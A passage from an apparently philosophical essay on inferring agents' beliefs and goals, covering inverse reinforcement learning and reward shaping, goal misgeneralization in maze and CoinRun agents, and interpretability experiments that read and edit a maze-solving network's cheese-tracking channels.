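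This last point is persuasive, and it fits the proposal that a tendency to take the means is part of having a goal. But while perception gives Nora's thoughts their subject, it doesn't fix how strongly she believes them. She and the umbrella seller could see the same clouds and have the same concept of rain. Chalmers's argument may establish that they are both thinking about rain, but not whether either of them gives it a probability of 0.5 or 0.8.

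### Looking inside the bettor

Williams assumes that people think in a language of thought, with inner symbols that can occur in many different beliefs and desires, whereas earlier interpretivists started from a whole person and their behavior. One reason for his assumption is Block's example of a machine that behaves exactly as a person would because it looks up every response in an enormous table. It has all of our behavioral dispositions but, according to Block, none of our beliefs. If he is right, no principle for interpreting behavior can be enough by itself.

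Chalmers thinks Williams's view of inner symbols is close to conceptual role semantics, which Chalmers calls inferentialism. Williams holds that a symbol stands for whatever makes the person most rational overall, while many inferentialists hold that it stands for whatever makes certain key inferences valid. For example, the two rules for "and" are valid only if the symbol means "and". Chalmers prefers the inferentialist approach because it explains content one concept at a time and doesn't require a complete theory of what makes a person rational. He would extend "valid" to cover means-end reasoning, much as Kenny did. He admits that inferentialists still have to say which inferences are the key ones without assuming what the symbols mean.

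Inner role can help distinguish water from gin only if it includes perception. Suppose we swap "water" and "gin" throughout our description of Nora's beliefs and desires. Every step from one thought to another keeps its form, so a role confined to those steps can't determine which description is right. But Nora also applies the symbol W when she sees a running tap or a puddle, and if W stood for gin, she would be wrong nearly every time. A wide conceptual role can therefore determine whether W stands for water or gin in her beliefs, and the result also applies to her desire because it contains the same symbol.

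The tie between Nora and the umbrella seller is harder to break. Watching how they respond to evidence doesn't break it, even though probabilities are supposed to change with evidence and utilities aren't. Suppose they both hear a forecast that is four times as likely if it is going to rain as if it isn't. Nora's probability for rain rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the seller's from 0.8 to about 0.94. Nora's products are now 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for dry weather, a ratio of 4 to 1. The seller's are about 0.59 and 0.15, which is also 4 to 1, so the two still agree about every bet.

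It would be better to look at what confidence does apart from guiding choices. The seller should be more surprised than Nora by a dry day and, if honest, should say that rain is likely. *Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Elliott, 2024) distinguishes approaches that measure belief in this more direct way, often by comparing levels of confidence, from those that measure it by how it combines with desire to produce choices. If some state inside the seller responds to clouds and forecasts, determines how surprising a dry day is, and stays the same when the value of money changes, it is a good candidate for the belief that it will rain. We could then divide the products by the strength of that belief to find how much the seller wants a pound in the rain.

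This works only if the agent has separate states for belief and desire to find. Baccelli notes that the products of probability and utility are enough to predict many kinds of behavior. A simple creature might store only one number for food on the left and another for food on the right, with no separate record of how likely the food is or how good it would be. Its choices would fit many pairs of probability and utility, and nothing inside it would favor one pair over the others. We could still have good evidence that it was seeking food.

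## Inferring a reward function from what an agent does

Nora and the umbrella seller made one bet at a time, but most agents make choices that lead to further choices. A long series of choices should give an observer more evidence. Computer scientists study such series in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards what to do. They usually assume that the agent and the observer both know what each action leads to, which makes the observer's problem easier than it was with the bettors.

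### A robot and its charger

Suppose a robot moves around a two-by-two grid of squares with a charger in the north-east square. It starts in the south-west square. At each step it tries to move north, south, east or west, and if a wall blocks it, it stays where it is. The task ends when it reaches the charger.

The robot's policy is the rule that gives its action in each square. One policy is to go north from the south-west square, east from the north-west square and north from the south-east square. A reward function gives a number for each move, such as 10 for reaching the charger and 0 for anything else. The value function gives the total reward the robot can expect from each square onward if it follows a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor of 0.9, the north-west and south-east squares have a value of 10, and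 the south-west square has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any square. The policy described above is optimal, and so is the one that instead goes east from the south-west square.

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer knows the policy and tries to work out the reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. If every reward is zero, for example, all policies are equally good, so the robot's is optimal. An observer could also suppose that any move outside the robot's policy would reduce its reward by 1. The charger would then be irrelevant, and the robot would just like making these moves, as Nora might just like holding an open umbrella.

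Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward function that is zero everywhere, but they offered it only as a heuristic, and the robot's actual reward function may not be the one that maximizes this margin.

### Changing every reward and no choice

Other reward functions are harder to dismiss. Give each square any number you like, called its potential, but give the charger 0. Then add to the reward for each move

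0.9 × (potential of the next square) – (potential of the present square).

Programmers call this potential-based shaping, and use it to guide a learner toward a distant reward. Suppose the potentials are 10 for the south-west square, 20 for the north-west and 30 for the south-east.

| Move | Old reward | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-west to north-west | 0 | 18 – 10 | 8 |
| North-west to charger | 10 | 0 – 20 | –10 |
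| South-west to south-east | 0 | 27 – 10 | 17 |
| South-east to charger | 10 | 0 – 30 | –20 |
| North-west to south-west | 0 | 9 – 20 | –11 |
| South-east to south-west | 0 | 9 – 30 | –21 |

Every reward has changed. Even bumping into a wall now has a reward of –1, –2 or –3, depending on the square, and the reward for reaching the charger is negative. But the northern and eastern routes still have equal totals, since 8 + 0.9 × (–10) and 17 + 0.9 × (–20) both come to –1. Both totals were 9 before, so each has fallen by 10, the potential of the starting square.

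The same happens on every route, because the robot loses on leaving a square whatever it gained on entering. Entering the north-west square adds 0.9 × 20 = 18. Leaving it one step later takes away 20, but rewards then count for 0.9 as much, so the loss is also 18. Only the potential of the starting square has no earlier gain to cancel it. All policies therefore lose the same amount, so the best policies don't change.

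In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping of this kind never changes which policies are optimal. Apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, any other change to the rewards can alter which policies are optimal in some environments. Abel and Ho give the example of someone training for the Boston marathon who takes satisfaction in beating the previous day's time. Unless slipping back is equally unpleasant, this runner does best by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again.

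### What better evidence can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what several kinds of evidence leave undetermined about a reward function, even when the observer has unlimited evidence.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Which actions are optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
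| How often a noisy agent takes each action | Shaping, and how the reward for an action is divided among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of whole journeys | Shaping, if all starting squares have the same potential, and rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of journeys | Only the rewards for impossible moves |

An agent's mistakes can show how much it wants something. In the north-west square, going east is worth 10, bumping into either wall 9 and going south 8.1. Suppose a noisy robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to e to the power of its value. It will go east about 53% of the time. If reaching the charger were worth 20 instead of 10, it would go east about 77% of the time. A perfect robot would always go east in both cases, so its choices wouldn't show how much it wanted to charge. But shaping subtracts 20 from the value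 of every action in that square, so it doesn't change the noisy robot's percentages.

Comparing parts of journeys does reveal shaping. The old rewards give 10 for the step onto the charger from the north-west and 0 for the step from south-west to north-west, so the step onto the charger is better. The new rewards give –10 and 8, so it is worse. A person can make such comparisons when asked, but an animal or a robot may never have to.

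How rewards are divided among results matters when the environment changes. Suppose a robot on a wet floor takes an action that leads to one of two squares with equal chances. Rewards of 4 and 6 for the two results have the same average as rewards of 0 and 10, so the robot behaves the same either way. If the floor dries and the first result now has a 90% chance, the averages become 4.2 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that the rewards an observer infers can match an agent's behavior perfectly in one environment and still be completely wrong wherever the effects of actions have changed.

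Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use such changes to narrow down the reward. They study agents that give up some reward to keep their choices varied, so that every action has some chance of being chosen. For any such policy, and any value function the observer picks, exactly one reward function yields both. The robot has 3 squares with 4 actions each, which makes 12 unknown rewards. Its policy supplies only 3 independent probabilities per square, because the four must add up to 1. Those 9 probabilities leave one unknown for each square, which is why the observer can pick each square's value freely.

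A second policy, from an agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor, can supply the missing information. Suppose the robot becomes more impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5. With the old rewards it still goes to the charger. With the shaped rewards from the table, it goes to the south-east square for a reward of 17 and then stays there, bumping into the wall. Moving to the charger would bring an immediate penalty of 20, while the discounted penalties for bumping are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, which never total more than 6. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies for two discount factors, or for two sufficiently different environments, are enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

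Whether a new environment helps identify the reward also depends on whether the reward is attached to an action or to its result. With a wall north of the south-west square and the discount factor back at 0.9, a robot that gets the 8 in the table for trying to go north will try forever, since 8 at every step is worth 80. If it gets the 8 for arriving in the north-west square, trying to go north earns –1, and it takes the eastern route, as the robot with the unshaped reward does. Cao and colleagues define rewards in the first way. Ng, Harada and Russell define them in the second, so on their definition the shaped and unshaped rewards can lead to the same behaviour in any layout. Even on the first definition, observing the robot in two environments can fail to identify its reward. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement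 Learning* (2022), this happens when different potentials in the two environments produce the same shaped reward.

### When the observer doesn't know how the agent plans

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent gets from its rewards to its actions. People often fail to get what they want, and not just at random, so an observer has to work out their way of planning as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this part of the agent its planner. A planner is anything that takes in a reward function and puts out a policy. The same policy can come from many pairs of reward function and planner:

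| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 10 for reaching the charger | Chooses the actions that lead to the most reward |
| –10 for reaching the charger | Chooses the actions that lead to the least reward |
| 1 for each move in the robot's policy, 0 for any other | Takes whatever pays most at this step |
| 0 for everything | Makes the same moves whatever the rewards are |

Any reward function fits any policy, since the planner might ignore rewards and produce that policy regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. Watching the robot for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer already knows everything the robot would ever do.

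Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same facts by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of reward function and planner produces the policy in one easy step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two pairs in the table need a program only slightly longer than the policy's, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The second pair is the first with two minus signs added, so we can't use simplicity to choose between those two either. A machine that chose the second pair and tried to help would keep the robot away from its charger.

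They also argue, without claiming a proof, that the description people would find reasonable is more complicated than these because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable description of those people would have to include the size of that difference. The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the reasonable description was a single character, but such a language would be contrived.

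Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Davidson's principle of charity and Grandy's principle of humanity are assumptions of this kind.

The pair with the minus signs threatens conceptual role theory less than it seems to. If a state of the robot combines with the information that the charger is to the north and makes the robot go north, that state does what a desire to charge does. Calling the state an aversion and the planner perverse relabels both parts without changing the role of the whole. Bo, who "wanted" water but always kept away from it, was a similar case. With people, we also have evidence besides what they pursue, since someone who hated what they pursued would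 presumably be upset to get it.

The planner that ignores rewards is a more serious rival, because it resembles Block's machine with its enormous table of responses. Outcome devaluation can't exclude it in principle, since a table could also list what the rat does after falling ill. But the shortest program for a complicated policy may not look like a table. In a large building, the shortest way to describe all the robot's moves is probably "take the shortest route to the charger". If the robot's own program worked like that, it would contain something very like a goal, even if an observer had classified the robot as a planner that ignores rewards. Researchers can find out only by looking at how the agent produces its behavior, which is possible with a neural network.

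### Working out beliefs from goals

Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a policy and a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers the remaining case, inferring a model from a policy and its goals.

Their agents follow instructions, such as to reach one place and then another, or to do either of two things. Suppose a robot is on a slippery floor, so that trying to go north works 70% of the time, and an observer doesn't know this. In a simplified version of their method, the observer tells the robot to commit to one of two results, such as "more than six successes" or "six or fewer", and then to try ten times. A competent robot commits to more than six. If the choice is between more than seven and seven or fewer, it commits to seven or fewer. The observer can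 conclude that the chance of success is between about 0.65 and 0.74. The robot is in effect betting, but because the observer has set the goal, the observer doesn't need to work out how much winning is worth to the robot in different circumstances.

Richens and colleagues prove that if the true chance of some result is P, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 – P) / ((n – 1)(1 – δ))).

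Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0 and an outcome has a 50% chance, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51, and at most 0.05 when n is 201. The paper also tests the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents there failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, but the models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, although an observer can only get less accurate models from them.

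The method recovers the actual chances of events in the world, but an agent's beliefs about them can be wrong. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent does well according to its own model, though not necessarily in reality, the same procedure recovers that model. This is closer to finding out what the agent believes. They do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or knows what is in it. An agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about these chances.

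An observer who knows an agent's goals can learn a lot about its beliefs, and one who knows its beliefs and how it plans can narrow down its goals. Nobody gave Nora her desire for water as an instruction, so an observer trying to learn what she believes has to start by guessing what she wants.

### Whether shaped rewards mean the same

Abel and Ho compare goals to sentences. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and its passive version have different forms but the same meaning. They suggest that in reinforcement learning, rewards are the form of a goal and preferences over policies are its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's total reward, so it changes the form of the robot's goal but not its meaning.

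It isn't obvious that a conceptual role theorist should agree, because the robots differ inside. One gets a reward of 10 for reaching the charger, while the shaped robot gets –10. Schroeder, who defines desire by reward, might have to say that the shaped robot dislikes charging and does it anyway.

But the shaped robot passes a devaluation test. Suppose each robot's battery is full, and charging is worth 10 less than before. The unshaped robot then has no reason to go anywhere. Neither does the shaped robot, because every route now comes to –10, and so does standing still forever. Nothing it does suggests that it wanted to be in the north-west square for its own sake.

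Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another reason to think the difference is superficial. Instead of adding shaping rewards, a programmer can use the potentials as the robot's first estimates of what its actions are worth. A shaped robot that starts with no expectations earns 8 for its first move north, which is 8 more than it expected. A robot with the old rewards, which starts by expecting 10 from the south-west square and 20 from the north-west, earns nothing for the same move. But it now expects 20 from its new square, which is worth 18 when discounted for the one-step delay, so it is also 8 better off than it expected. Wiewiora proves that the two robots continue to make the same adjustments as they learn, so the shaped robot's apparent liking for a square has the same effect on learning as the other robot's high initial expectations.

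The impatient robot is the best evidence on the other side. With a discount factor of 0.5, it goes to the charger under the old rewards but keeps bumping into a wall under the shaped ones. If a state's role includes what it would do in other circumstances, as Block holds, the two sets of rewards have different roles. Abel and Ho could reply that the discount factor is part of the rules for combining rewards, so changing it and expecting the rewards to keep their roles is like changing a language's grammar and expecting the old sentences to keep their meanings. This is a fair reply for a robot with a fixed discount factor, and a role theorist can accept that such a robot has the same goal under either set of rewards. It is less convincing for people, whose patience varies from day to day.

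A bigger problem is that we don't ordinarily think of desires as being about policies. If the charger is always in the north-east corner, a robot that wants to charge and a robot that wants to be in that corner will rank all policies alike. On Abel and Ho's view, the two goals would then have the same meaning, although one is about charging and the other is about a place. Abel and Ho could include floors where the charger is somewhere else, so that the two rankings would differ. But then the meaning of a goal depends on which floors we include, and if a robot has only ever seen one floor, facts about the robot may not determine which others to include.

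### Wanting to keep going the same way

If preferences over policies are meanings, ordinary rewards cannot express some of them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and look for a reward function that makes exactly the acceptable ones optimal. They consider Markov rewards, which depend on the current move, not on what happened earlier. They prove that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no such reward function exists.

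One of their examples is a robot that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. It has four acceptable policies, one for each direction. If all four are optimal, every direction must be an optimal choice in every square. But then a policy that goes north from one square and east from the next is also optimal, and it isn't acceptable. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition. A set of policies can be the optimal ones for some Markov reward only if each square has a fixed menu of actions and the set contains every policy that chooses from those menus.

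Abel and colleagues also found these failures when they drew sets of acceptable policies at random for small environments. In nearly every setting, some of the sets fitted no reward function. But *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura 2023) proves that several reward functions together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues 2022) reports that a richer description of the agent's situation can also resolve such a counterexample. If the robot's situation includes the direction of its last move as well as its square, a penalty for each change of direction will keep it going the same way.

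Nora might want to go on holiday to the same place every year without minding where. Her desire contains the concept "same", and to act on it she has to remember where she went last time. A robot that registers only the square it is on has nothing that could play the role of that concept, so changing its rewards won't give it a goal like hers.

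## A neural network that looks for cheese in a maze

If a neural network controls an agent, researchers can look for the agent's goal in the steps between what it sees and what it does. One of the first networks they searched this way moves a cartoon mouse through mazes on a screen. Some of the network's internal signals track the cheese's location, and changing one of them can send the mouse to a place where there is no cheese.

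### Reading and changing a network's activity

The mouse's network takes in a small picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It does this through a series of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the results of the layer before. These results are the network's activations, and they change with every new picture.

Many layers arrange their activations in channels. A channel is a grid of numbers laid out like a coarse copy of the picture, so a number near its top left mostly reflects the top left of the maze. About halfway through, the mouse's network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations.

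A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read information, such as the cheese's location, from these activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is in the activations, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers need an intervention, which means changing some activations while the network is running and seeing whether its actions change.

The two methods can give different results. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move to a goal square in a grid described in text. Probes on a single layer located the goal to within two squares on average, even in the largest grids. In preliminary tests, they then edited one layer, at the places where the probes worked, as if the goal or the agent had moved. This didn't change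 what the model did. Its choices changed only when they edited every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer.

### The cheese and the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the mouse by rewarding it for reaching the cheese. In one version, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they then put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner, finding its way through the maze as well as before. They call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

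The mouse's behavior during training fit at least three descriptions: it wanted cheese, it wanted to be in the corner, or it wanted each of these in different circumstances. Its behavior in the new mazes is strong evidence against cheese, but doesn't show that it wanted exactly the corner. It might have wanted to get as far up and to the right as possible.

Langosco and colleagues also trained mice with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. The larger the region, the more often the mouse went to the cheese in new mazes, but the corner still attracted the mouse somewhat until the region was quite large. This is surprising because going to the corner no longer fits the training as well as going to the cheese. If the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, a mouse that goes to the corner square will often miss it.

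"Cheese" is also only one description of what the mouse might be after. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it seems to have been looking for something yellow more than for a line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) began by repeating this experiment with the same code, and found that about one agent in 500 learned to solve the task in an unusual way.

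Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, most of them with a second target after the first, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a score, so that the chance that the agent chose A over B depended only on the difference between their scores. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the agent chooses A 73% of the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's favorite in 90% of the rest.

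So these agents had fairly consistent preferences between objects they had never had to compare in training. Shape usually mattered more to them than color, the reverse of what happened with the yellow gem, and they often still preferred the first target's features after training on the second. We therefore can't work out which features an agent will pursue just from what its latest training rewarded.

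### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the goal inside a mouse trained with the cheese in the top right 5 × 5 region. They started with its behavior in about 5,000 mazes where the path forked, with the cheese one way and the top right corner the other. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A formula using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese if the cheese was many steps from the fork, far from the fork in a straight line, or far from the corner.

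This supports describing the mouse as pursuing cheese in some circumstances and the corner in others. Straight-line distance helped predict the mouse's choice even after the analysis accounted for the number of steps. This is odd, because the mouse has to walk around walls, so only the number of steps should matter. Seeing cheese nearby apparently attracts the mouse, whether or not it can reach the cheese quickly.

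Mini and colleagues then looked through the 128 channels by eye and found 11 that tracked the cheese. Channel 55, for example, had high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, they ran it on one maze but replaced the values in the 11 channels with values from another maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the most likely action at the fork changed in 11% of cases. When it was in different places, the action changed in 40%. The channels evidently affect the mouse mostly by carrying information about where the cheese is, but they seem to carry some other information too, since the action sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place.

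They could also write a location into a channel by hand. Setting one number in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even when there was real cheese somewhere else. They measured how well this worked by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct route to a chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 over all the squares. Editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. This is still limited control, since a mouse with a 0.695 chance of taking each correct step would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 3% of the time.

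The edits worked best for squares near the route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector as the mouse moved around made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They also made a vector for the corner. Adding that vector attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away.

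### A false belief or a new desire

When an edit to channel 55 sends the mouse to an empty square, the mouse may want cheese and falsely believe that there is some there, or it may just want to be on that square. These descriptions differ in content as well as attitude, since the mouse wants cheese in one and wants to be in a certain place in the other. Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, and their edits as retargeting the mouse, but the mouse would go to the square in either case. An observer of Nora had the same trouble deciding whether she wanted water or gin, and looking inside the network hasn't yet resolved it.

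Direction of fit favors treating the high numbers in channel 55 as a belief, because they move when the cheese moves, just as the detective changes his list to match what the shopper buys. The edited number persists even though the mouse can see that the square is empty, as a desire might, but only because the researchers put it back at every step. The network has no memory and calculates its activations afresh from each picture, so the number would otherwise be gone by the next step.

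The cheese vector also seems to carry information about where the cheese is. Subtracting it often had the same effect on the mouse's moves as removing the cheese from the picture, though in a few mazes the effects differed. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. If the vector carried the strength of a desire for cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was, and adding it should have made the mouse keener to reach the cheese. But adding it did nothing when the mouse could already see the cheese, which makes sense if the vector carries the information that there is cheese in a certain place.

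The network's later layers look more like the source of instructions. According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, many channels in the network's last convolutional layer amount to "go up", "go right", "go down" or "go left". When the cheese is outside the region where it appeared in training, they often point toward the top right instead of toward the cheese. So the network can represent the cheese's location in its middle layers and still send the mouse somewhere else. Channel 55 also represents a place rather than a direction, and the right move toward that place depends on the walls and the mouse's position.

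There is some evidence on the other side. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared two ways of training a network to find its way through a maze. DQN learns how much each action is worth, while PPO adjusts the policy directly. The two-by-two grid with a charger in the north-east illustrates the difference. The north-west and south-east squares are mirror images, each one step from the charger, but the robot has to go east from the first and north from the second.

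DQN produced similar activity in situations that were mirror images in this sense, while PPO did so in situations that called for the same action. The mouse was also trained with PPO, so we might expect its activations to be closer to instructions than to a map. But this result is about the overall pattern of activity, so a few channels could still map the cheese.

Channel 55 may both describe where the cheese is and direct the mouse to it, like the states that Millikan thinks describe and direct at once. The mouse was only ever rewarded for reaching cheese, so the cheese's location was useful to it only for getting there. The signal might then mean something like "the cheese is here, go to it", with nothing in the network separating the report from the command. The mouse's trips to the corner don't refute this, because one command can override another. But they do show that the signal isn't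 enough to move the mouse by itself, as we would expect of a belief. Belief seems the best of the three descriptions, but only by a small margin.

### Tests that could decide

A useful test would be whether the network uses the signal for anything besides choosing where to go. Nora can use her belief about the glass to get a drink or to put out a match. Besides its policy, the mouse has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps with training. Researchers could edit channel 55 and see whether this estimate rises as the mouse approaches the empty square. But a rise would be hard to interpret, because the mouse might expect cheese there or might value the place itself.

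It would be better to give the network another job, such as reporting which half of the maze contains the cheese. If an edit changed both the report and the route, the network would be using the signal as information. It would have to learn to report this during its original training, because an output researchers added afterward would be just another probe.

The other test is a version of outcome devaluation. Researchers could train a mouse in mazes where the color of the border shows whether cheese earns a reward or a penalty. If channel 55 still tracked the cheese when it earned a penalty, and the mouse kept away, the signal would be information about cheese and the desire would be somewhere else. Adding the signal at an empty square should then attract the mouse when cheese is rewarded and repel it when cheese is penalized. If the signal instead moved to whatever the mouse was heading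 for, it would be a better candidate for a goal.

Neither test would settle what the original mouse's signal means, because the extra training might itself separate information from motivation. If a mouse has never had to distinguish "there is cheese there" from "go there", there may be no fact about which one its signal means.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an edit that looks more like a change of goal. The agent had learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before reaching a gem. Even in a maze with no locks, where it could go straight to any of them, it went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time. The keys hadn't moved, and the edit didn't specify a location.

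But activations in that layer normally rise as the agent collects keys, so the edit may have put the network in roughly the state it would be in once the blue key was gone. An agent that always wants the keys in the same order would also go for the green key if it falsely believed that it already had the blue one. So even an edit that changes which object an agent pursues might work by changing a belief.

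The mouse seems to have separate channels for cheese, but in this network the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, with different strengths. Many edits to single channels worked only with values higher than 99.9% of those that normally occur, so they may not show what the channels usually do. Setting activations to zero is better evidence because zero is within the normal range. When the researchers did this in three arms of a four-armed maze, the agent went to the remaining arm every time.

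The language model in the grid shows why it matters whether a failure comes from a belief or a goal. Arghal and colleagues used their probes to reconstruct the grid as the model seemed to represent it. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid. Many of its mistakes therefore look like those of an agent that wants to reach the goal but is wrong about where things are. The reconstruction was far from perfect, though, since the model's moves overall fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one.

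### When value and action come apart

The critic is a problem for the view that a single signal plays the whole motivational role. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it ran right to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, next to a wall. Its critic learned to give high estimates near the wall, whether or not there was a coin. When they let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 trials, even though the critic's estimate had been highest just before the wall.

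The critic's estimate suggests that this agent wanted to be at the wall, but its actions suggest that it wanted to keep moving right. Its actions are probably the better guide, because the critic's estimate is more like an expectation of reward than a desire, and the agent no longer needs it after training.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that information about a goal can be enough to evaluate a state exactly but not enough to choose an action, though the critic and the policy may have disagreed only because training was imperfect. Suppose an agent is at 5 on a number line and loses one point for each step until it reaches its goal. Goals of 4 and 6 are both one step away, so they have the same value. A code that records only the distance to the goal is 1 in both cases, which is enough to calculate the value but not to choose between stepping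 left and right. A code that subtracts the goal from the agent's position also shows which way to step, because it is 1 for a goal of 4 and –1 for a goal of 6.

Hyeon and colleagues call a code value-sufficient if, once we know the agent's situation and the code, learning the goal itself would tell us nothing more about the value. A code is action-sufficient if learning the goal would tell us nothing more about the best action. They prove that for any value-sufficient code, the missing information about the action is

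I(A; G | S, V) – I(A; Z | S, V).

Here A is the best action, G the goal, S the situation, V the value and Z the code. The first term is how much information the goal gives about the action once the situation and value are known, and the second is how much of that information the code supplies. If goals of 4 and 6 are equally likely, the first term is 1 bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. The distance code supplies none of it, so 1 bit is missing, while the signed code supplies all of it.

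In simulated tasks where a robot arm moves blocks, one part of the system passes coded goals to another part that chooses the movements. When Hyeon and colleagues replaced codes learned from values with codes learned from actions, success in one four-block task rose from 1% to 28%. In a small grid where they could calculate everything exactly, codes that gave the goal's direction but not its distance tended to succeed, even though they lost information about value. A code that contained only the value did badly.

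If researchers found a signal in the mouse that rose steadily as the mouse got closer to what it was looking for, they would have good evidence that it had a goal. But two goals at equal distances would produce the same signal. To tell them apart, researchers would need a signal that also helped determine which way the mouse went. So the part of motivational role that guides choices can distinguish contents that the evaluating part does not.

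It doesn't follow that a goal's code must contain directions. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained simulated four-legged robots to reach goals in a large maze. The robots succeeded 30% of the time when the codes gave the exact walking distances from many landmarks to the goal, and 32% of the time when random numbers replaced those distances, a difference well within the margin of error.

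The random codes worked because each square of the maze had its own code, so the robots could learn what to do for each square. The distance code on the number line failed because it was the same for goals that needed different actions. Sakib and colleagues tested only navigation, and richer codes may help with other tasks. But a conceptual role theorist would expect their result, since a symbol can stand for water without resembling it, as long as the thinker uses it differently from the symbol for gin.

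## A neural network that plans in the game of Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until every target has a box on it. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. Researchers use the game to study planning, usually with four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that plays the game well. It has no built-in planning procedure or model of what its moves will do. During training it earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Unlike the mouse's network, it has a memory. It runs its three layers three times before each move and carries the results over to the next move, so it could make a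 plan and keep it.

### Reading and editing the plan

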